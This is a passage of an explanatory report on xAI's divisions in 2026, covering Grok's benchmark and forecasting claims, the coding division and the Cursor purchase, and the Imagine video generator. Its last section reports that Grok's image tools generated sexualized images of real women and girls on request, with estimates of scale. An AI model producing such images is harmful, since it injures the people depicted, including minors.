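The best-funded of the known start-ups came later, from three co-founders who were still at xAI in February. Faisal (2026) reports in *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million* that Zhang, Dai and Kroiss launched Epochal on 24 November 2026. Zhang, its chief executive, put in $100 million of his own money, and the company disclosed no outside investors. Two of the three founders were among the four people Musk had chosen to lead xAI's divisions.

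Epochal wants to teach AI to predict the future. Its first product, Time Portal, lets AI agents browse the web as it stood on a chosen date, using an archive that the company says holds more than a trillion pages from the past 30 years. An agent can read what people knew on that day, make a forecast and then compare it with what happened. Traders test strategies on old market prices in much the same way. The method works less well if the model's training data covers later events, because the model may then reproduce the outcome instead of predicting it.

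## What was the Grok division for, and how did Grok compare with its rivals?

Musk wanted the Grok division to make Grok useful to people in their jobs, and gave engineering, law and medicine as examples. In *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, the transcript of the all-hands meeting, a presenter says the team wants Grok to do more than answer questions, so that a user can ask it for a finished slide deck as well as legal information.

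Office work is harder for a language model because it takes many steps, and one early mistake can spoil the rest. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will complete the task without an error only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), compared with 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. A small gain in reliability therefore matters far more for an agent than for a chatbot that answers a single question.

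The presenter also predicted that knowledge workers would produce ten times as much within a few months. Even a perfect model could hardly have achieved this. Someone who spends 30% of the week in meetings and on other work that Grok cannot do could produce at most about 3.3 times as much (1 / 0.3) if Grok did everything else instantly.

Merging the voice team with the main Grok team made sense because a spoken assistant needs the same reasoning ability as a chatbot but has much less time to respond. Live conversation works best with a delay of under half a second, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*.

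### Paid experts as judges

Musk wanted experts rather than public benchmarks to judge Grok. He called their approval "the only eval that really matters" (an eval is a test of a model).

Public benchmarks mostly use questions with short answers that a program can check. A legal memo has no such answer. It can cite the right statute but miss the deadline that decides the client's case, and a simple program would not catch that error as a lawyer would. Public questions also circulate on the web and can end up in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

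Outsiders can learn little from a company's report that its experts approve of its model's answers unless they know who chose the questions, how often the experts disagreed, and whether the experts knew which model had written each answer. xAI's specialists both write training examples and grade answers, so Grok may learn their particular preferences, and its approval rate could rise without Grok becoming more useful to anyone else.

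Expert grading is also slow. If experts approved 80% of one version's answers and 85% of the next version's, xAI would need about 440 graded answers from each version to be reasonably sure that the difference was not chance. At 15 minutes an answer, grading both sets would take 220 hours of expert time for one field.

The company kept using benchmarks. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), which announced a new model in September 2026, consisted largely of benchmark scores and gave no results from expert panels. Outside testers had meanwhile found another way to deal with leaked questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, bases 60% of its general ranking on tests whose questions or answers it keeps private. Readers have to trust the tester, but it gives every developer's model the same hidden questions.

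### How many people used Grok?

RTÉ's *Musk reorganises xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* called Grok's website a distant third in January 2026. Similarweb put Grok's share at 3.4%, and ChatGPT's site had about 19 visits for every visit to Grok's.

Generative AI websites averaged 9.5 billion visits a month in the year to May 2026, up 70%, according to a later Similarweb study cited in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026). A 3.4% share of that would be about 320 million visits a month. A site whose visits grew by 70% would only have kept its share of the market. Grok did better than that, since Constantin listed it among the services that were surging while ChatGPT's share fell.

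Similarweb's January figure covers only visits to the website. It leaves out people who use Grok inside X, in its mobile apps or in a Tesla, and companies that use it through the API. The Grok team's presenter said Grok was in more than two million Teslas, but some of their drivers may never speak to it. The web figures also leave out some of its rivals' users, such as people who use ChatGPT's mobile app, so a complete count would not necessarily raise Grok's share.

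Paying customers are a firmer measure of demand, and Grok's 1.9 million subscribers were fewer than half as many as X's.

### The claim to first place in voice

Musk claimed that xAI was number one in voice but didn't name a test. He probably meant Big Bench Audio, on which xAI had announced a first place on 17 December 2025 in *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025). Artificial Analysis runs the test, which has 1,000 spoken questions that require reasoning. According to Aigazine, Grok answered 92.3% correctly, ahead of voice models from Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

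The lead did not last. An undated Aigazine article put Grok second with 92.9%, behind a system at about 97%, so Musk's claim may already have been out of date when he made it. A new version, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, scored 97.1% in April, compared with 97.6% for Step-Audio R1.1 and 96.6% for the best models from OpenAI and Google. The test had 1,000 questions, so only ten correct answers separated the top four. Chance could move any of their scores by about a percentage point in either direction, so their order meant very little.

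A harder test separated them more clearly. Artificial Analysis gave voice agents 278 customer-service scenarios in which they had to use tools and complete a task over several turns of conversation. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reported that Grok came first but completed only 52.1% of them. Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0* cited company figures showing that version 2.0, released in August, reached 56.5%, against 45.7% for OpenAI's model and 37.7% for Google's. Musk's claim therefore had better support in August than in February, although Grok still failed more than four tasks in ten.

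### The claim to first place in forecasting

Musk also said a version of Grok 4.20 had beaten all other AIs at predicting events. He most likely based this on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Models estimate the probability of events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI pointed out, they cannot have seen the answers in training.

ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

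In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that an early version of Grok 4.20, run in October 2025, had tied for second place in a ranking of forecasting accuracy. It scored 0.102, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, came first with a score 0.017 lower. Grok tied with an entry from the company Cassi that combined forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and it ranked ahead of both of those models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer rivals, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, did not appear in the ranking until late February.

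The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic was also uneven. The organizers ran those companies' models, while xAI prepared its own entry. It gave Grok web search, X search and a programming tool, and averaged eight forecasts for each question. Averaging reliably helps under this scoring rule, where lower scores are better. If two forecasts for an event that happens are 60% and 90%, they score 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. A single forecast of 75%, the average of the two, scores 0.0625.

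By July 2026, Cassi was the top AI system on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. This result is consistent with a tie but does not prove one. If xAI's two entries were truly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would still produce a shortfall as large as theirs about 15% of the time. The superforecasters' predictions also dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

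Musk may instead have had a stock-trading contest in mind. Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models*, reported that Grok turned $10,000 into about $11,060 in Alpha Arena, where AI models traded with equal sums. The season lasted only two weeks, from 20 November to 3 December 2025. If eight traders with no skill held unrelated portfolios that each moved by about 2% on a typical day, the best of them would on average be up by about 8.5% after nine trading days. Grok's gain of 10.6% is not much better, so it is poor evidence of forecasting ability.

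### From Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.7

xAI released Grok 4.20 in February and Grok 4.3 in April. The change was largest in office work, the division's main goal. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Grok 4.3 scored 1,500 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, 321 points more than Grok 4.20. These are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player's rating depends on results against others. On the usual scale, a lead of *d* points gives an expected share of wins of

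1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 321 points means that judges should prefer Grok 4.3's work about 86% of the time.

Grok was still well behind its rivals in general ability. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Grok 4.5, released on 8 July 2026, was an attempt to regain that lead. It was the first Grok trained with help from the coding company Cursor, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. It scored 54 on the index. Within about a week, OpenAI had released a model that scored 59 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released one that scored 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

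Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August and briefly seemed to justify Musk's talk of velocity. Its score of 61 was 23 points above Grok 4.3's, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind two Anthropic models at 62 and 63, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). SpaceXAI also charged less than OpenAI, at $2 per million input tokens (word fragments sent to the model) and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30. On long office tasks, Grok 4.6 needed about half as many steps as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, though it scored lower.

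Musk then promised Grok 4.7 in three to four weeks and predicted that it would "exceed all current models", as Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported. It came out almost six weeks later, on 21 September. The company's own results cover the three fields Musk had named in February, along with office work.

| Test | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical engineering | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
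| Legal work | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| Multi-hour office work (Elo) | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |

Grok led in engineering and law, although its law score was below 20%, too low for a law firm to rely on. In medicine it came last of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol's higher clinical score is enough to refute Musk's prediction, because that model was already on sale when he made it. In office work Grok was very close to the best model, Fable 5.1, and its 21-point deficit implies that judges would prefer Grok's work 47% of the time.

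SpaceXAI chose these tests, and the choice affects how Grok compares with its rivals. On GDPval, for example, SpaceXAI reported 1,695 for Grok 4.7 and 1,542 for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. A month later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis published a revised index that no longer included its version of GDPval, and Astra came second overall.

Claude Opus 5.5 led the October index with 58 points, and Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with 50. Grok 4.7, still the company's newest model in late November, could have ranked no higher than seventh, and no Grok model led any of the index's nine tests. Grok's rank clearly fell, but its gap of eight points or more is not directly comparable with its two-point gap in August, because the new tests are harder and spread the models further apart.

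Grok's price advantage had also shrunk. In August, Artificial Analysis spent $0.84 per task to run Grok 4.6, far less than list prices suggested its closest American rivals would cost. By October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol ranked third with 55 points at $1.27 per task, on a harder set of tasks.

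## Did the coding division catch up as promised?

On 10 February 2026, Musk told staff that he expected Grok Code, xAI's programming model, to be "state-of-the-art in two to three months", or by about 10 May at the latest. xAI missed that date. Its models came close to the best coding models from OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer, after xAI began training them with Cursor, the AI code editor company that SpaceX bought for $60 billion.

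*Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, the transcript of the meeting, also records the division's lead, almost certainly Kroiss, calling coding one of the company's highest priorities. He said he had long doubted coding models, but that recent ones wrote decent code, which engineers still had to review. He spoke of engineers becoming ten times as productive, and said that each generation of Grok Code was now training the next. Musk then predicted that by the end of the year AI would probably write finished programs directly, so people would not "even bother doing coding".

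Musk also said that xAI would "do the same thing with coding" as with Imagine, which he said had risen from almost nothing to first place in six months. Taken literally, this gave the division until about 10 August, three months more than his other forecast allowed.

### Programs without source code

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C++ that people can learn to read. A chip runs only machine code, a long series of numbers that stand for very simple instructions. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code, and the file it produces is called a binary. A line of source code that multiplies a price by a quantity might become four instructions: fetch the price, fetch the quantity, multiply them and store the result.

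Musk expected AI to create binaries directly and make them more efficient than any compiler could. This is possible in principle, because a compiler has to produce code that works for every input the source code allows. Suppose a program adds two long lists of numbers. Many chips can add eight pairs at once, but if the compiler can't rule out that the lists overlap in memory, it may have to add one pair at a time. An AI that knew where the lists came from could safely choose the faster instruction. But a C programmer can give the compiler the same information by adding one word, so programmers can get some of the gain while still writing source code.

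Skipping source code would also make programs harder to check. Source code contains names and comments that explain what each part is for, which a binary can omit. Engineers could still test what the program does, but tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Binaries also leave more room for error because they are longer. If 1,000 lines of source code become 10,000 instructions, and a model gets each line or instruction right 99.99% of the time, the source code will be free of errors 90% of the time and the binary only 37%.

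Binaries are also harder to repair. With source code, an engineer can change one line and run the compiler again. Adding an instruction to a binary moves everything after it, so references to those places have to change as well. A binary for an Intel chip also will not run on the chip in a phone, while a compiler can often produce a version for each from the same source code. An AI could write both binaries from one description in English, but that description would then serve as the source code, and the AI might interpret it differently each time.

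Musk's own company still relied on source code late in the year. On 10 November he said the company had replaced JAX and SGLang, two outside software packages, with its own systems for reinforcement learning and inference, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). The new systems are written in C and C++, which both need a compiler. The rewrite took six to eight months and involved engineers who had worked on software for Starlink and SpaceX's Starship rocket, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's next major model. A more efficient binary would help most in software that keeps thousands of expensive chips busy, so this is strong evidence that Musk's forecast was wrong for his own company.

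### The missed deadline

In March 2026, a month after the meeting, Musk admitted that xAI was behind in coding. Kroiss and Zhang, who both worked on it, had left by the end of that month, and xAI hired two executives from Cursor.

xAI's first coding agent, Grok Build, came out as a test version on 14 May, four days after Musk's later date. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) presented it as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic's Claude. Grok Build runs in a terminal, a window where programmers type commands. For a complex task it can first write a plan, which the developer can approve, comment on or rewrite. It then edits the code and displays each change for review. It can split a large job among several agents working at the same time.

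Few people could use Grok Build at first. Ticong reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI Launches ‘Grok Build,’ a Coding Agent for Developers* that it required a $300-a-month subscription, while OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had 4 million weekly users. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* describes it as available to all SuperGrok and X Premium Plus subscribers. Those plans are cheaper, so the company probably widened access soon after the launch.

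Grok Build's reported score at the time was 70.8% on SWE-bench Verified, meaning it solved 354 of the test's 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description and the project's code from before the fix, then edits the code. Automated tests that the model has not seen check whether the problem is gone and the rest of the program still works.

Rivals were well ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, scored 88.7%, according to the blog post *Grok 5* (2026). Another blog post, *How to Use Grok 4, Claude 4 & GPT-5 in 2026* (2026), lists 87.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as the highest public score. The posts name different leaders, but the two scores differ by only five or six problems. By either account, the best model failed on about 60 problems and Grok Build failed on 146.

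The 70.8% that news reports gave for Grok may also have been an old figure. xAI's launch page included no score, and xAI had reported the same score for an earlier model, Grok Code Fast 1, in August 2025. If the news reports reused that score, the new product may have done better. Even so, no published result from May put xAI near first place.

### The purchase of Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models that suggest and make changes. Its users could choose among models from several companies. Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers picked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral.

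In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor later that year for $60 billion, or it could pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. Moon described the $10 billion as an investment in Cursor. If it was a payment for work, SpaceX had already committed to spending that much, and buying Cursor would cost an additional $50 billion.

The companies started combining their products before SpaceX had decided. *Composer 2.5 Launches in Grok Build, Targets Coding Market* (Hisokawa, 2026) reports that Grok Build began offering Composer 2.5 on 1 June, two weeks after Cursor released the coding model. xAI was therefore offering its subscribers another company's coding model less than three weeks after launching its own agent. Cursor had trained Composer 2.5 partly by having it rebuild features of existing programs and rewarding it when the result passed the tests.

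In June, SpaceX chose to buy Cursor. Moon wrote on 8 July that the companies had not yet revealed a decision, but that week Peers was already calling Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary" in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, paying in shares.

### How close did Grok come?

Grok 4.5, the July model that Cursor helped train, was a general model that the company designed largely for coding. Musk called it "Opus-class", after Anthropic's Opus models, in a post that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted.

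The coding division caught up on one independent measure, Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, which tests a model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools and runs its commands. Grok 4.5 in Grok Build scored 76, level with GPT-5.5 in Codex and one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, according to Techzine. Grok 4.5 cost much less to run than GPT-5.5.

Grok 4.5 did less well on other tests. The newsletter *Model Drop* listed its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind as SWE-bench Verified, as 64.7%, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80.4% for Fable 5. On DeepSWE, another software engineering test, Grok 4.5 scored 62% when the company ran the test itself. It scored 53% on a newer version with a neutral harness, where Fable 5 scored 70%. The change of version may account for part of the nine-point drop, but the drop is still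 a good reason to treat company figures with caution.

Early users described a fast model that still made mistakes. The engineer Addy Osmani said it was the first Grok he would call "frontier-adjacent". He admired its speed of about 110 tokens a second, which matters to a developer waiting for an agent to finish. One of the programmers whose trials he collected got noticeably better work from it on an advanced task, but it also invented a few Python errors.

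Grok 4.6 arrived on 12 August, almost exactly six months after Musk compared coding with Imagine. xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) includes five coding tests, and the model led none. It came within a point of Fable 5 on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, but on Terminal-Bench, a set of long tasks in a terminal, it scored 26% while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.6%. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios he would not say Musk's company had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

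The newest detailed scores are for Grok 4.7, released in September. They come from Cursor's *Grok 4.7 の紹介*, so they too are company figures.

| Coding test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.3% | 37.6% | 37.3% | 57.9% |

Grok 4.7 improved on its predecessor in all three tests and nearly doubled its score on the terminal test. It had roughly caught up with GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 scored almost the same on DeepSWE, and the small differences may be due to chance, which moves a score of 70% by about two points even on a test with 500 tasks. But Fable 5.1 was 20 points ahead on the longest tasks, where an agent has to work for hours without losing track.

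Both rivals have released newer models since. Asked on 10 November whether the next Grok, version 4.8, would beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Musk said it would not and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, 凤凰网 reported. He thought Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in another two or three months. Nine months after the meeting, he was again estimating that first place was about three months away.

### Did each model train the next?

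The coding lead used the term "recursive self-improvement", which means a loop in which a model helps its developers build a better one, which then helps them more with the next. In the weakest version, engineers use the model to write and debug the software that trains its successor. xAI was already doing this in February, when it let Grok Code run for hours to check that complex changes to the training system would work. In the strongest version, the model would choose and run the experiments without engineers.

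There is good evidence that the company used one model to make training examples for another. Before releasing Grok 4.6, it used Grok 4.5 to regenerate the worked solutions for supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training in which a model imitates good examples. It then used automated checks to remove faulty solutions.

A model can improve its successor this way because developers can select its best work. A model that solves a hard programming task in 30% of its attempts has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁸). If the developer keeps only the successful solutions, the next model trains on its predecessor's best answers instead of its typical ones. Coding suits the method well because developers can easily find out which attempts worked by running the program.

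SpaceXSI also used Grok Build's own agents to rewrite Grok Build. *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) relays the company's account that a small team finished the rewrite in a few weeks after expecting it to take several months. Only the company knows how realistic the original estimate was.

The claim that each model helps to train the next is therefore true. There is much less evidence of the "exponential takeoff" that the coding lead described in February. If progress were accelerating, new models should come faster or bring ever larger gains. Grok 4.6 followed Grok 4.5 after 35 days, and Grok 4.7 took another 40. In early December, more than 70 days after Grok 4.7's release, Grok 4.8 was still in testing. Musk had said in June that the company would release a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, according to Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing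 at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026).

AI may still have been speeding up parts of the work, since larger models take longer to train and Musk gave the rewrite in C and C++ as one reason for the delay to Grok 4.8. But if AI had made the engineers ten times as productive throughout, the rewrite would have taken them five to seven years without it, which seems unlikely.

### OpenAI's withdrawal and return

Two weeks after SpaceX completed the purchase, OpenAI moved to stop supplying models to Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, proposed a shutoff on 12 November and said OpenAI would not provide future models in the meantime. The company wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated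 OpenAI's terms. It linked to a Forbes article on the admission that xAI had used data from OpenAI to train its own models.

This was a reasonable concern, because the owner of an editor may be able to record what other companies' models write in it, and those records would be useful for training Grok. But OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since Codex competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision made access to models a competitive weapon. The contract may explain the timing, since it gave OpenAI only a limited period to cancel after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI could have lost the right to cancel if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved.

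OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access to its existing models. It extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. On 30 November SpaceXSI renamed Cursor Grok Build, a name it had previously used only for its terminal agent. Two days later OpenAI announced a new agreement to keep its models in the editor, with stronger protections around the use of their output. Developers also gained the GPT-6 models, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold.

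### What SpaceX got for the money

The purchase came after the coding division had failed to catch up. Before xAI arranged the option to buy Cursor, Musk had admitted that xAI was behind, the coding lead had left, and the company had hired from Cursor. The division was therefore unlikely to have been close to producing the best coding model in the world.

But better engineering would not have given xAI the customers or data that Cursor had. Public source code mostly shows finished work, while a code editor can record which suggestions developers accept, which they rewrite and what they try when a program fails. Coding agents have to learn this kind of behavior. Collecting such records takes many users, and Grok Build had only just opened to subscribers.

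Data cannot explain the full price, though. On 28 June, almost seven weeks before SpaceX owned Cursor, Musk said that Grok 4.5's training had already included Cursor's data. The April partnership had been enough to obtain it. Owning the company kept rivals from buying it and ending the arrangement, and gave SpaceX Cursor's staff and income.

Cursor brought in $608 million in the 48 days between the closing and the end of September, according to SpaceX's accounts as reported in 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). That is a rate of about $4.6 billion a year, more than the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's whole AI segment, including X. SpaceX paid about 13 times that annual revenue for Cursor. The revenue figure doesn't show how much Cursor keeps as profit, because it has to pay other companies when its customers use their models.

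It is also unclear how much Cursor improved Grok. The base model for Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), three times as many as the model then answering most questions on X. The extra size would probably have helped even without Cursor's data. Peers gave Cursor only part of the credit for the progress.

The purchase was therefore a quick way to repair a division that had fallen behind, though it did more to bring in customers than to improve quality. The renamed Grok Build still offers models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and its terminal version lets developers continue work they began in Claude Code or Codex. This is a sensible way to keep users who liked Cursor for its neutrality, but a company with the best coding model would have less reason to offer competing ones.

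## What did Imagine achieve, and what safeguards did xAI have?

Musk presented Imagine as the success that the coding and Macrohard divisions would repeat. Within six months, its team had built a video generator that came first in an independent ranking, and xAI said people were making more videos with it than with all its rivals combined. But in the weeks before the meeting, users had prompted Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children, and governments in Asia, Europe and North America had responded with blocks and investigations.

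According to *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, the transcript of the all-hands meeting, the Imagine team started "pretty much from scratch" in about August 2025. A presenter said that xAI had no diffusion code then. By February, Imagine was part of every suitable xAI product, and X users could press and hold any picture in the app to edit it or turn it into a video. But Grok had been able to make images since August 2024, so xAI already had users for the team's new software.

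### How diffusion works

Diffusion is a way of making pictures by removing noise. In training, software takes a real picture with a caption and mixes in random values, like the static on an old television. The model then has to estimate the noise. For each number that makes up the picture, the mixture is

noisy value = √*a* × original value + √(1 − *a*) × noise

where *a* runs from 1 for a clean picture to 0 for pure static. Suppose a point has a brightness of 0.8, the noise is −0.5 and *a* is 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. A model that correctly estimates the noise as −0.5 can reverse the sum and recover the 0.8. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimated noise and the true noise, over an enormous number of pictures and noise levels.

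To make a new picture, the model starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, following the user's prompt. A video model does this for many frames together, so objects move consistently. To edit a photograph, the model also receives the photograph and fills in the changed parts using patterns from its training. If someone asks it to undress a person, it therefore generates a fake body and attaches it to a real face.

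### Did Imagine outproduce everyone else?

A presenter said that users were generating close to 50 million videos a day, more than every other provider combined "to the best of our knowledge", but gave no video figures for other providers. The number is plausible because TechSpot (2026) reported that xAI had announced 1.245 billion videos in 30 days on 2 February, or 41.5 million a day. Either use had grown by a fifth in eight days, or the presenter was quoting the figure for a busy day. At the maximum length of 10 seconds each, 50 million videos would be almost 16 years of footage.

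The presenter claimed 6 billion images in the last 30 days and compared this with 1 billion in 30 days for Google's image generator, Nano Banana. Li reported in *The Gemini app has generated 1 billion Nano Banana Pro images* that Google's figure counted only Nano Banana Pro, the newer and more restricted version, and only in the Gemini app. Free users could make three images a day with Pro before falling back on the original Nano Banana, which allowed up to 100. Android Central's *Google's Nano Banana Pro hits key milestone* reported that Google's Josh Woodward gave the period for Google's count as 53 days, not 30. That count therefore ended in mid-January, about when xAI's began.

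xAI left the original Nano Banana out of the comparison altogether. That model made 5 billion images in its first seven weeks or so, according to Digital Camera World's *Nano Banana has generated 5 billion images in two months*, which also gave a figure for Adobe's generator, Firefly.

| Generator | Images | Period | Rate per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine | 6 billion | 30 days to early February 2026 | 6 billion |
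| Nano Banana Pro | 1 billion | 53 days from 20 November 2025 | 0.57 billion |
| Nano Banana | 5 billion | About 7 weeks from 26 August 2025 | About 3.1 billion |
| Adobe Firefly | 24 billion | First 16 months | 1.5 billion |

Imagine made more than ten times as many images as Pro alone, a bigger lead than xAI claimed, but less than twice as many as both Google models combined. At the meeting, Musk said he thought xAI was making more images and video than all of its competitors combined. Google's two models and Firefly together make about 5.1 billion images every 30 days, so for images he would be right only if OpenAI and all other competitors together made fewer than about 900 million. His claim looks doubtful, though this is a rough test because the rates come from different months.

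These counts are also weak evidence of quality. Six billion images a month is about 10 for each of the roughly 600 million people who, by Musk's count, use X in an average month. Most of those people probably made none, so the rest must have made many more than 10 each, which is easy when the tool is one press away in an app they already use. The total also rises if a service returns four versions of each picture instead of one. Users who dislike the first result may try again, so a weaker model can produce a higher total.

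Comparisons with other companies' videos are better evidence of what Imagine achieved. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reported that Imagine 1.0, released in early February, topped an independent quality ranking at a fraction of its competitors' prices. Musk's claim to first place in video was therefore reasonable when he made it. DoNews' *SpaceXAI发布Imagine Image 2.0模型，上线Grok平台* (2026) reported that in August the company's Imagine Image 2.0 model ranked second for both making and editing images on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes.

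### The forecast of 20-minute videos

One Imagine presenter predicted that by the end of 2026 xAI would "likely" have models that could make a 10- or 20-minute video in one shot, without intervention. Users would later be able to enter the worlds in these videos and interact with them in real time. Another presenter said there was a good chance that xAI would build a metaverse, a shared virtual world, before Meta did.

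Imagine 1.0 made clips of up to 10 seconds. A ten-minute video is 60 times as long, but it can take much more than 60 times as much computing. Many video models compare every part of a clip with every other part, which keeps a character's face the same throughout. With 60 times as many parts, these models make 60², or 3,600, times as many comparisons. Engineers can avoid most of these comparisons by comparing only parts that are close together in time, but then a character may not look the same as they did five minutes earlier.

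People were already making longer films by joining clips. TechSpot described a 50-second film by xAI's creative ambassador, Dogan Ural, in which an android flies over a landscape and plays the cello. In March xAI added a feature called "Extend from Frame", and Musk showed a 30-second video on 11 March, according to BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Gets 30-Second Video*. If he made it with the new feature, it was several shorter clips joined together. AdGreetz's *Grok Imagine Video*, an undated notice from a company that offers the model to its customers, lists clips of 1 to 15 seconds. Even a ten-minute video would be 40 times as long as a 15-second clip and 20 times as long as Musk's demonstration.

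For a while Musk wanted to put more into video. When OpenAI dropped its video generator, Sora, in late March, he wrote that "we are doubling down" and promised that the next Imagine release would be "epic", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026). Zhang, who led the division, left at about the same time.

In November the company laid off around 60 people who worked on Imagine, most of the team, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) described Musk as sidelining Imagine while SpaceX earned more than half its money by renting out computing power. At the February meeting, Musk had predicted that most of the world's AI computing would go to understanding and generating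 video in real time, and that xAI would lead in it. In early December, a few weeks remained to meet the forecast of 10 to 20 minutes, but the company is very unlikely to do so after dismissing most of its video team.

### Sexualized images of real people

The transcript does not mention that Grok's image tools had become famous that winter because people used them to undress women in photographs. Such cases began to surface in May 2025, some months before the Imagine team started work, and by late December the practice was a trend on X. A user would reply to someone's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Some users asked for sexual poses, and others for blood and bruises. Most of the targets were women and girls.

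Nobody has a full count, and the estimates measure different things:

- **Requests.** Reuters reviewed ten minutes of requests to Grok on 2 January and found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis. That is about 600 an hour, if those ten minutes were typical.
- **Images on X.** An analysis that Bloomberg reported covered 24 hours from 5 to 6 January. It put the number of sexually suggestive or undressed images at 6,700 an hour, 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake sites produced together.
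- **Apparent age.** In an analysis of 20,000 Grok images made between 25 December and 1 January, 2% of them, or about 400, seemed to show people aged 18 or younger. Thirty showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.
- **Grok's website and app.** The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics examined 800 pieces of content recovered from outside X, where the material was more graphic. Almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young people in sexual activity.

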